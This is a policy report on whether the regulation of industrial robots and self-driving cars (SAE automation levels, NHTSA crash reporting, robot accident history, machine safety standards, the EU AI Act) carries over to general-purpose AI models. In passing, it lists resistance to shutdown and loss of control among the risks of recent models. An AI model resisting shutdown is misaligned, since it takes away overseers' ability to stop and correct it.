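# Robot and Self-Driving Car Accidents as Models for Regulating General-Purpose AI

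## The regulatory tools and how to tell whether they were borrowed

Industrial robots and self-driving cars were the first machines linked to artificial intelligence to kill people. Governments and courts dealt with those deaths through safety standards, crash reports, investigations, recalls, permits and lawsuits. Lawmakers are now writing rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which people can put to many different uses. Some of the new rules resemble existing vehicle rules. The resemblance may come from copying, a common source such as aviation, or separate invention. The origin matters because a rule that works for cars may depend on a feature of cars that AI models lack.

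### The machines

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, typically an arm fixed to a factory floor, that welds, lifts or moves parts. An employer controls the space where the robot works and can fence it off. A car shares the road with strangers, and software can take over more and more of the driving from the person at the wheel.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels and is the usual reference for how much of the driving has passed from the person to the system. The examples in the table follow the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

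| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | Blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help on steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human, who supervises while software steers and controls speed | Lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control |
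| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Software, under set conditions; a human must take over outside them | A "traffic jam chauffeur" |
| 4 | High driving automation | Software, under set conditions, with no human needed | Robotaxis in cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Software, everywhere | None on the market |

Regulators usually mean Level 2 by "driver assistance". Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. A robotaxi, a driverless passenger vehicle for hire, is Level 4. A Level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work.

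The levels describe what the designers expect each party to do, even if the party does something else. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. By the same logic, a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when it steers itself for half an hour while its owner looks at a phone. Smith's *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* pointed out in late 2024 that Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" features both functioned as Level 2, so by that definition the company was not making automated vehicles.

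An early SAE summary, *Automated Driving*, called the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Lawmakers have since moved toward using them in law. A bill that a House committee approved in May 2026 would have the Secretary of Transportation either use SAE's definitions or revise them. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, because it would adopt the levels and then regulate only from Level 3 upward. In Brooks's view, this would "federalize the Level 2 Loophole", under which manufacturers sell partly automated cars without adequate checks on driver attention or on where the feature works. The objection has force because, if a company's duties depend on the role it designs for the human, it can reduce them by declaring that the human is in charge.

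Level 3 shows that the boundary is not clear-cut. SAE treats the software as the driver at that level, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, told states that vehicles at Level 3 and below need a licensed driver. This advice appears in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Highway Officials*, part of NHTSA's 2017 guidance.

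General-purpose models have no comparable scale and no operational design domain. The same model may draft letters and write software. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that because these uses share no purpose, the only common features a regulator can find are technical properties such as model size and computing power, which do not correspond to any particular harm. Model-level rules therefore tend to be broad and shallow.

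Lawmakers have gone ahead regardless. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the approach as governing a class of models by their capabilities rather than a class of applications by their uses. Such rules usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't control those copies, a problem carmakers don't face in quite the same way.

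### Who regulates vehicles in the United States

In *National AV Safety Forum*, a March 2026 speech, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison described the two main jobs federal law gives the agency. It writes and enforces minimum performance standards, and it oversees defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard covers the technology.

Manufacturers certify their own compliance with the standards. No federal official has to approve an ordinary new car model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards, and NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the agency must follow the test procedures in the standards when it tests for compliance. A manufacturer does not have to design a vehicle that can undergo those exact tests.

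The standards were written when every vehicle had a human driver. The braking standard for light vehicles, for instance, measures stopping distance when a given force is applied to a foot pedal. None of the standards covers how well software drives. As Morrison told an industry audience in January 2026 (*Road Rules*), a vehicle that meets all the applicable standards can therefore go onto public roads whatever system drives it, and the agency then monitors its performance through reports of crashes and other unsafe behavior.

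As a result, a robotaxi with conventional pedals and mirrors needs no federal permission, even though software drives it. Most Level 4 vehicles have kept such controls. Zoox had to get an exemption before it could carry paying passengers because its robotaxi has no manual controls or mirrors. It received one on July 30, 2026, for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. To grant it, NHTSA had to find the vehicle at least as safe as one that meets the standards.

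NHTSA has started to fill the gap. It plans tests of driving competence that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to its entry in the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. Morrison said in March that no government had yet written truly objective requirements of this kind, and that the obstacles were deciding which aspect of performance to measure, which metric to use, and how safe is safe enough. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a law firm briefing (Fischer, 2026), reported that in September 2026 the agency was still preparing the advance notice that begins such a rulemaking. AI legislators therefore had no driving test for software to copy, although that is the standard people might most expect to find in vehicle law.

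States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set insurance rules. The Congressional Research Service found that 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles by June 2026. Federal standards override differing state standards on the same aspect of vehicle performance, but there is no federal standard for driving competence, so states have been able to act.

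Software that drives doesn't fit this division well because it is both equipment and driver. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that NHTSA regulates the driving system as motor vehicle equipment. The states still set the rules of the road that the system must obey. The federal strategy of September 2026 did not change this division, but it noted that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect, which is rarely the case when a person runs a red light.

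### The tools

A safety standard sets minimum requirements for a product's performance or design. It works before harm occurs, provided someone can say in advance what to measure.

An incident report is a notice that a company must send to a regulator after a defined type of event. The main vehicle example is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, since amended, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems.

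In an independent investigation, a body separate from both the company and the regulator reconstructs an accident, works out its causes and recommends changes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this in the United States. It has no power to regulate, so its influence depends on whether others follow its advice.

A recall legally requires a manufacturer to tell owners about a safety defect and remedy it at its own expense. This duty applies even if the vehicle met every federal standard. For automated vehicles, the remedy is often an over-the-air software update.

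A permit is government permission that a company needs before operating a product or service. The government can attach conditions to a permit and can suspend it. California stopped Cruise, a robotaxi company, from carrying passengers in San Francisco by suspending its permit after Cruise failed to fully report a serious crash.

Liability lets an injured person seek compensation in court from whoever is legally responsible. Smith notes that a judge or jury can find a vehicle defective even if it met every federal standard, though the US Supreme Court has set some limits on this.

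These tools depend on one another. NHTSA needs crash reports to find possible defects. Because there is no federal standard for driving competence, the federal system relies mostly on oversight after vehicles are on the road. Copying one tool into AI law without the others could leave it with little effect.

### Evidence of borrowing

The strongest evidence that an AI rule was borrowed from vehicle or robot regulation is a citation to an earlier rule, reused definitions, or an explanatory document in which the drafters name their model. Shared authors or agencies are weaker evidence. A person who worked on car safety and later on AI policy could have carried an idea across, but could equally have picked it up elsewhere. Similar function is the weakest evidence. Many industries require companies to report accidents, so the drafters of an AI law with the same requirement may have taken it from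 aviation, medicine or cybersecurity, or come up with it themselves.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates how the test works. The paper classifies twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use, including some for monitoring. Ansari looks for lessons in the monitoring of financial transactions, the tracking of side effects from medicines and the reporting of aviation safety problems. The documented borrowing is therefore from those fields rather than from cars, even though the monitoring mechanisms might remind a reader of the Standing General Order.

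Other papers also pass over vehicles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British rules for content platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act, and concludes that governance of autonomous AI cannot simply replicate existing models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and excludes self-driving cars and industrial robots, tentatively suggesting that existing law suits them reasonably well. Three papers cannot show what legislators had in mind, but they are a reason not to assume that cars are the obvious precedent.

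Two regulatory tools may also resemble each other because both came from an older field. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the NTSB mostly works on aircraft accidents. Its methods helped make flying safe long before it looked at a self-driving car, so someone who calls for an NTSB for AI may be thinking of aircraft. Drafters have no duty to list their inspirations, so the lack of a stated source proves little about whether a law was borrowed. In such cases, the evidence supports at most a resemblance.

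### Do lessons from driving carry over?

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, argued for applying these tools to general-purpose AI in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). Her premise is that the AI in cars rests on the "same principles" as ChatGPT. A language model uses statistics from its training data to guess the next word, and a driving system uses statistics from its own to guess what an object is and how to steer around it.

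Cummings infers from this that both will fail in ways that are hard to predict. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. She compares phantom braking with how a language model's reply can change when a user reorders the words of a prompt. She also argues that models go out of date. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had predicted the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct readings from its laser sensor. For AI generally, she proposes that agencies define "reasonable operating boundaries" and issue permits accordingly.

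That article proposes extending vehicle regulation to other AI, but it does not show that any legislature took up the idea. If a later AI law did contain permits and operating boundaries, Cummings's career would be only the weaker sort of evidence that they were borrowed from vehicle regulation.

In early 2024, Scientific American published *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, an opinion article by Steven Shladover, a transport engineer who helped found a research program on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley. Shladover, by contrast, wrote of "fundamental differences" between a model that arranges words into sentences and a machine that drives on public roads. Driving puts the lives of passengers and bystanders at stake, so its software must be far more dependable than a language model in a desktop or phone app.

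According to Shladover, human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once in every 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years nonstop, and a crash with injuries about once in every 61,000 hours, or seven years. Complex software rarely runs that long between failures. He therefore wants companies to use automated driving systems only in conditions where they have shown that the systems behave safely, and to report near misses as well as crashes. He would also require audited safety management and a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the company has dealt with each foreseeable hazard. A regulator would have to approve the safety case before deployment.

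Both engineers want stricter rules for self-driving cars, but they disagree about what makes two technologies similar for regulatory purposes. Cummings looks at how the software works, while Shladover looks at what happens when it fails.

Both positions are somewhat weaker now. Cummings's account of what language models cannot do describes the models of 2023, which current models far surpass. Her point about unpredictable failure still holds, but her remedy is hard to apply to such general models. A regulator can mark out streets and speeds on a map, but nobody has an equivalent map of everything people may ask a language model to do. Shladover's contrast depends on a language model's mistakes causing no physical harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking and resistance to shutdown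 among the risks of recent models. Harm on that scale would exceed that of any car crash, so the two cases no longer differ as clearly in severity.

His figures show a difference between driving and general-purpose AI that has held up better. Regulators can count crashes per hour or mile of driving and compare software with human drivers. For a general-purpose model, there is no agreed unit of use for calculating such a rate, and there are few past accidents to count for the gravest risks.

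## Factory robot deaths, machine safety standards and the EU AI Act

Factory robots had their own safety standards long before self-driving cars reached public roads, and the European Union later based much of its AI Act on the same kind of product law. The two best-known robot deaths influenced these rules less than one might expect, as official documents mostly cite other accidents or none. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models takes a different approach from the one used for machines.

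### Williams and Urada

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where he helped run a five-story automated storage system for metal castings. One-ton transfer vehicles, wheeled carts with mechanical arms, moved the castings on and off the shelves. In January 1979, while the system was malfunctioning, Williams climbed to its third level, where a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Most accounts date his death to January 25, though the Michigan Court of Appeals gave January 26 in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987).

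His widow sued Litton Systems, whose Unit Handling Systems division had designed and built the storage system. The suit alleged negligent design and a failure to warn of foreseeable dangers. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family said the machine didn't even make a warning noise, and the jury deliberated for two and a half hours. In 1983 it found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. Litton later settled for less and admitted no fault.

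Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him enter with the lockout off, so the machine could run while he was inside. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989). It held that a manufacturer sued for its own negligence could not pass the cost to an employer that had never expressly agreed to bear it, and that workers' compensation law shielded Ford from sharing the damages. The courts therefore never decided how much of the blame was Ford's.

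Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on July 4, 1981, at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over it and then apparently started the robot by accident. The robot pinned him against a neighboring machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. The regional labor standards bureau concluded that workers did not know the machines well enough and that regulation was too weak. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two robots.

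### Which accidents the guidance cites

A third death led to early US guidance. On July 21, 1984, a robot at a Michigan die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole, and he died five days later. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, sent a team to the plant. That December it issued an alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), which recommended barriers with interlocked gates that stop the robot when opened, and motion sensors or light curtains as a backup. It also covered clearances, training and supervision. The alert describes the July death but does not mention Williams or Urada.

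NIOSH seems not to have known about Williams. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, published in 1985 by its parent agency, the CDC, called the 1984 case the first documented robot-related death in the United States. By then a jury in the same state had awarded the Williams family $10 million. The definition of a robot may explain the omission, since a cart in an automated warehouse differs from a factory arm. The way NIOSH learned of deaths may also explain it. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) recounts that a county coroner reported the 1984 case to a voluntary scheme for product-related deaths, which passed it to NIOSH. NIOSH could easily miss a death that nobody reported to such a scheme.

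Sanderson and colleagues also summarized four deaths in Japan. In the first, a repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. He was probably Urada, although the paper doesn't name him. They found that all five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix a problem, had got past a safety measure, and had been hit from behind and crushed against other equipment.

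The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, then published *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987). The guidelines list ten accidents from Japan, Sweden and the United States without names, dates or exact locations. The last, in which a robot pinned a worker against a "safety pole", matches the 1984 death.

There are more signs outside the United States that Urada's death may have influenced robot safety policy. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a 1985 Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, had cited a 1981 Japanese accident that appears to match his when it called for safer robot design. *Beware of robots!*, a 1982 newspaper item, mentioned British plans for robot guidelines alongside a recent death in a Japanese car factory, where the robot had supposedly gone berserk,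 but this does not show that the death prompted the plans. Japan amended its workplace safety ordinance in 1983 to cover industrial robots. The timing makes a link with Urada's death plausible but does not establish one, and *Labor Law*, a survey in the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law, gives the spread of robots as the reason for the amendment.

### The standards: R15.06 and ISO 10218

The first edition of the US robot safety standard, R15.06, appeared in 1986. Sanderson and colleagues were already quoting a 1984 draft, so the July 1984 death is unlikely to have started the work. The standard was voluntary, though OSHA told its inspectors they could use it to evaluate robot safety. OSHA still has no regulation specifically for robots and applies its general rules on electrical safety, machine guarding and lockout. Buyers often make the standard binding by writing it into their contract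 with the company that installs the robot.

The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 10218 in 1992 and a two-part edition in 2011. Part 1 covers the robot and its manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished installation and the integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools, conveyors and fences. The United States adopted both parts as R15.06-2012. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds guidance on robots that share space with people, previously a separate document. It also sets out the requirements for safety functions in more detail and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could make a robot dangerous. The United States adopted the 2025 edition as R15.06-2025.

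The introduction to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 gives the particular hazards of robots as the reason for the standard and names no accident. Accident statistics had a clearer influence on safety practice than any single death. By 1987 OSHA was citing Swedish and Japanese studies showing that many robot accidents happen during programming, adjustment and repair, when a person has to stand close to a live machine. The R15.06 rule of that time limited a robot to 10 inches (250 mm) per second while someone programmed it from inside its reach. The same figure appears in OSHA's current manual chapter, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* (2021). Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents in Japan still happened most often when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance and inspection.

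The official view of who is at fault in robot accidents has changed more than the accidents have. In its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* on the 1984 case, NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", who had ignored his training and his colleagues' warnings. OSHA's 2021 chapter describes what looks like the same accident, but lists inadequate guarding around the robot and a badly placed pole as possible causes and doesn't mention the worker's conduct. OSHA now recommends a method that assumes people will sometimes do what their training forbids. Under this method, the manufacturer and integrator are expected to address that risk before the employer relies on warnings.

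### Assessing one robot cell

A robot cell is a robot together with the equipment and safeguards around it. OSHA's chapter sets out a seven-step risk assessment based on guidance from the US robot industry. The example below applies it to the cell where the robot pinned the operator in 1984, because NIOSH recorded that cell's layout. The judgments are illustrative, since nobody carried out this assessment at the time.

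The assessment begins with the robot's intended use, which was to take a casting out of a die-casting machine, dip it in a tank to cool and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute. The team also has to write down foreseeable misuse and mark out the space the robot can reach.

The next step is to list every task that brings a person near the robot. These include programming and repair, but also tasks unrelated to the robot's work, such as OSHA's example of changing a lamp above the cell. In the cell where the robot pinned the operator, someone had to clear scrap metal from the floor. Another employee usually did this with the robot on hold, but colleagues had seen the operator inside while it was running. He had an air hose with him when the robot pinned him, so he may have been cleaning.

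The team then lists the hazards of each task. Someone clearing scrap could be hit by the arm, or trapped between the back of the robot as it swung and a fixed steel pole four inches thick. The company had installed the pole to limit the arm's movement if it went out of control. According to NIOSH, workers tended to watch the arm and assume that the area behind it was safe.

The team then rates each combination of task and hazard on three scales: how bad the injury could be, how often or how long a person is exposed, and how likely the person is to notice the danger and get away. Being crushed against the pole would get the worst severity rating. Exposure was regular if operators cleaned during production, and a person facing away from the robot had little chance of escape. Together, the three ratings give a risk level.

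The risk level also determines how reliable each safety device has to be. ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability from level a to level e. Level d, which the 2011 robot standard normally required, means a safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average.

The fifth step is risk reduction, which follows a fixed order. The team first tries to design the hazard out, in this case by removing the pole and limiting the arm's travel some other way, or by letting scrap fall into a chute that someone can empty from outside. The team then considers guards. The cell had a safety rail on two sides with an interlocked gate, but this left a 32-inch opening between the gate and the die-casting machine and a 19-inch gap at the other end. A full fence, which the company installed after the accident, would close both. Warnings, training and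 protective equipment come last, and under OSHA's chapter they cannot be the main remedy for a risk rated medium or higher.

An emergency stop belongs in the cell too, but only as a supplement, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. In 1984 a colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. The robot had stalled against the operator's chest and was still pushing, because it had not completed its programmed movement. Rescuers struggled with the handheld programming unit, and freed the operator only after fetching a second one from another robot. Cutting the power might not have released him either, so engineers have to design a safe stopped state. OSHA's 1987 guidelines warned that a sudden loss of power can make an arm drop, and called for robots that people could move by hand without the drive motors.

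In the last two steps, the team checks its ratings and choice of safeguards, then tests the finished cell. It confirms that opening the gate stops the robot, measures how far the arm travels before it halts, and trains the workers. If a safeguard later proves ineffective, work has to stop until the team has revised the assessment.

OSHA wants a separate risk assessment for every installation, even when two robots are identical, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The risk depends on the setting as well as the robot, so a manufacturer that sells only the arm cannot fully assess it.

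### The European product-safety system

Europe made this kind of assessment a legal condition of selling a machine. The Machinery Directive of 1989, which the EU replaced with a new version in 2006, sets broad safety requirements. European standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a machine complies if its manufacturer follows one. The manufacturer performs a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements, before attaching the CE mark. For some dangerous types of machine, an independent organization called a notified body may have to take part. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order them off the market.

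The 2006 directive's preamble mentions the social cost of the "large number of accidents" that machinery causes but cites no specific accident. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive on January 20, 2027. It requires a notified body to examine safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

The AI Act uses the same structure for high-risk AI systems. These include AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, for which existing EU law already requires an outside assessment. They also include AI for listed uses such as screening job applicants. In both cases, the provider has to manage risks, document the system and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. A system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those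 standards cover. The system carries a CE mark, and national authorities monitor the market.

The AI Act explicitly borrows from existing product law. Recital 9 states that the Act's rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system of product law, and cites the legislation by number. The Act also resembles machinery law in its details. Article 9 requires providers to remove risks through design where feasible, then control the risks that remain, then give users information and, where appropriate, training. The Machinery Directive uses the same order. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

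The three steps could also have come from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which contains them in wording slightly closer to the AI Act's. The drafters demonstrably adopted the shared system of EU product law, of which machine safety is one old and influential part. Recital 47 of the AI Act mentions increasingly autonomous factory robots as products that must operate safely, but no recital mentions Williams, Urada or any other robot accident.

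The dates on which the Act applies have changed. The harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on new fixed dates.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date agreed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
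| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on sale before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in the listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The new dates depended on formal adoption by both institutions, so the consolidated text of the Act shows what is in force. Under the terms announced in May, machinery would also leave the Act's direct scope, and the Commission would add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. Although the AI Act borrowed much from the system that machine law belongs to, factory robots would then come under machine law alone.

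### The separate chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators worked out the final version in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models familiar. The Act defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A high-risk system, by contrast, has an intended purpose, and its provider assesses the risks of that purpose.

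All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-weight, has a free license and poses no systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above its computing threshold, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

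A model gets no CE mark, and no notified body examines it before release. The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. National market surveillance authorities have no such role for models. Until harmonised standards for models exist, a provider can rely on a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter does keep product law's presumption of compliance for providers who follow a future harmonised standard.

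The code also reverses the order of the machine assessment. An integrator starts with the tasks people will perform and works out what could hurt them. Under the code, a developer starts with four severe outcomes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then assesses whether its model could contribute to any of them. This is sensible when nobody can list the tasks, but it offers less assurance. A team that has gone through every task in a robot cell has some reason to think it has found the main hazards, but testing a model for four outcomes reveals little about other harms.

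### Whether the method fits a general-purpose model

The machine safety method relies on a known use, a bounded space and a safe stopped state. A general-purpose model has no known use of the kind this method needs, but a system built on it may have one. If a company turns a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the use is known, and a team can list the tasks and the people a mistake would hurt. Article 25 of the Act follows this logic. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

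EU machine law usually treats a robot arm sold without a tool or a specific application as partly completed machinery. Its maker supplies technical documents and assembly instructions, but the arm gets no CE mark under machine law, and whoever completes the machine assesses the whole. The AI Act's requirement that model providers inform the companies that build on their models has a similar effect, although the Act does not present it as a copy of the machinery rule.

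The comparison is limited because a bare robot arm can do nothing until someone installs it, while people can use a language model directly through a chat window. Some of the gravest risks, such as help with a biological weapon, come from the model's own capabilities, regardless of who builds on it. Assessing each finished product would miss these risks, which is a good reason to impose some duties at the level of the model.

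A bounded space is harder to find for a general-purpose model. Some robots now work beside people without a fence. According to OSHA, such a robot may slow down and stop as a worker approaches, or it may limit the force of any contact to values that researchers have set for each part of the body. Engineers could give up the fence because they could measure distance, speed and force instead. A developer can confine a model to an isolated computer or limit which files and accounts it may use. These limits resemble a fence, and testers can check them. But a user can still take the information in the model's answers anywhere, and nobody can measure harmful advice the way engineers measure the pressure of a robot arm on a hand.

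A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot stop copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Even after a developer shuts down its own model, code that the model has already written may keep running, and a business that relies on the service may fail without it. NIOSH's training advice from 1984 applies here with little change: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." Stopping a model safely therefore requires planning for whatever it has already started, just as the die-casting cell needed a way to release a trapped person as well as a way to halt the arm.

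## How crash reporting works for self-driving vehicles

Federal researchers learned of the 1984 robot death only through a voluntary reporting program. In June 2021, NHTSA made crash reporting mandatory for self-driving vehicles with its Standing General Order. Before that, the agency had few sources of timely crash notices, and these varied by manufacturer, according to its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

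### What the 2021 order required

The order requires reports only from the companies it names, not from car owners. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) gives the original number of companies as 108. The list attached to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) includes carmakers, robotaxi operators such as Waymo and Cruise, parts suppliers, and technology companies such as Apple and Nvidia.

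Federal vehicle safety law lets NHTSA order "any person" to file reports. Using this power, NHTSA issued the order without the public comment period that precedes a formal rule. It still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal demands for information. OMB granted a six-month emergency approval one day after the request, according to NHTSA (2021).

A company had to report a crash on a US public road if its driver assistance or automated driving system had been engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two other cars collide as a result.

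The company had one calendar day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, any vehicle needed a tow, or the crash involved a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It then had to file an update on the tenth day. These rules covered both Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. For automated driving systems, companies also had to report every lesser crash by the 15th of the following month, or file a form confirming that they had nothing to report. Late, incomplete or false reports could lead to fines of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

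NHTSA removes personal information from the reports and publishes them as data files, which it now aims to update monthly. Companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. Those fields hold much of what an outsider would need to understand a crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in the federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

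### Why the trigger is easy to apply

Suppose a van hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light and cracks its bumper. Under the 2021 order, the operator had to establish that the impact caused damage and that the software had been on within the 30 seconds before it. The operator did not have to decide who was to blame or whether the software had made a mistake. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted a "broad and objective" definition so that companies would make fewer subjective judgments about what counts.

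A driving system may hand control back to a person moments before an impact. The 30-second window also prevents a company from avoiding the order by saying that the system was off when the car crashed. NHTSA justifies the window's length by citing the time a handover takes and drivers' confusion about whether they or the software are in charge.

The order's definition of "notice" has a weakness. A company's reporting deadline starts when it receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. But the company has no duty to look for crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the result in two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up the collection to report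 crashes. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets continuously, so their reports are likely to be more complete than those on privately owned cars. A maker of Level 2 systems whose cars transmit detailed crash data may file more reports than a competitor simply because it knows about more crashes. A prompt report can still be incomplete, as when Cruise left out part of what happened in a 2023 crash.

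### How the amendments narrowed the order

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved filing to a new web portal. The substantive changes came in the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Event | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
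| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, if involved in any of several ways | 1 day, same test | 5 days, only if struck |
| Airbag deployment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |
| Lesser crash, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a damage threshold |
| Month with nothing to report | Form required | Form required | No form |
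| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports, unless it has nothing to add to a report it learned of the crash from | Usually one reports |

The 2023 version widened the order in one respect by defining "engaged" to include a failed attempt to switch the system on, so a crash after such an attempt also counts.

The 2025 damage threshold is $1,000. Below that amount, an operator still has to report a crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. In the cracked bumper example, the van hit the robotaxi, so the crash drops out of the data if the repair is likely to cost less than $1,000. NHTSA set the threshold because minor collisions of this kind had rarely given it anything to act on. The threshold requires some judgment that the original trigger avoided, because someone has to estimate the repair cost and work out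 which vehicle struck which. It also complicates comparisons over time, since a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new criteria.

### The 2026 request to continue

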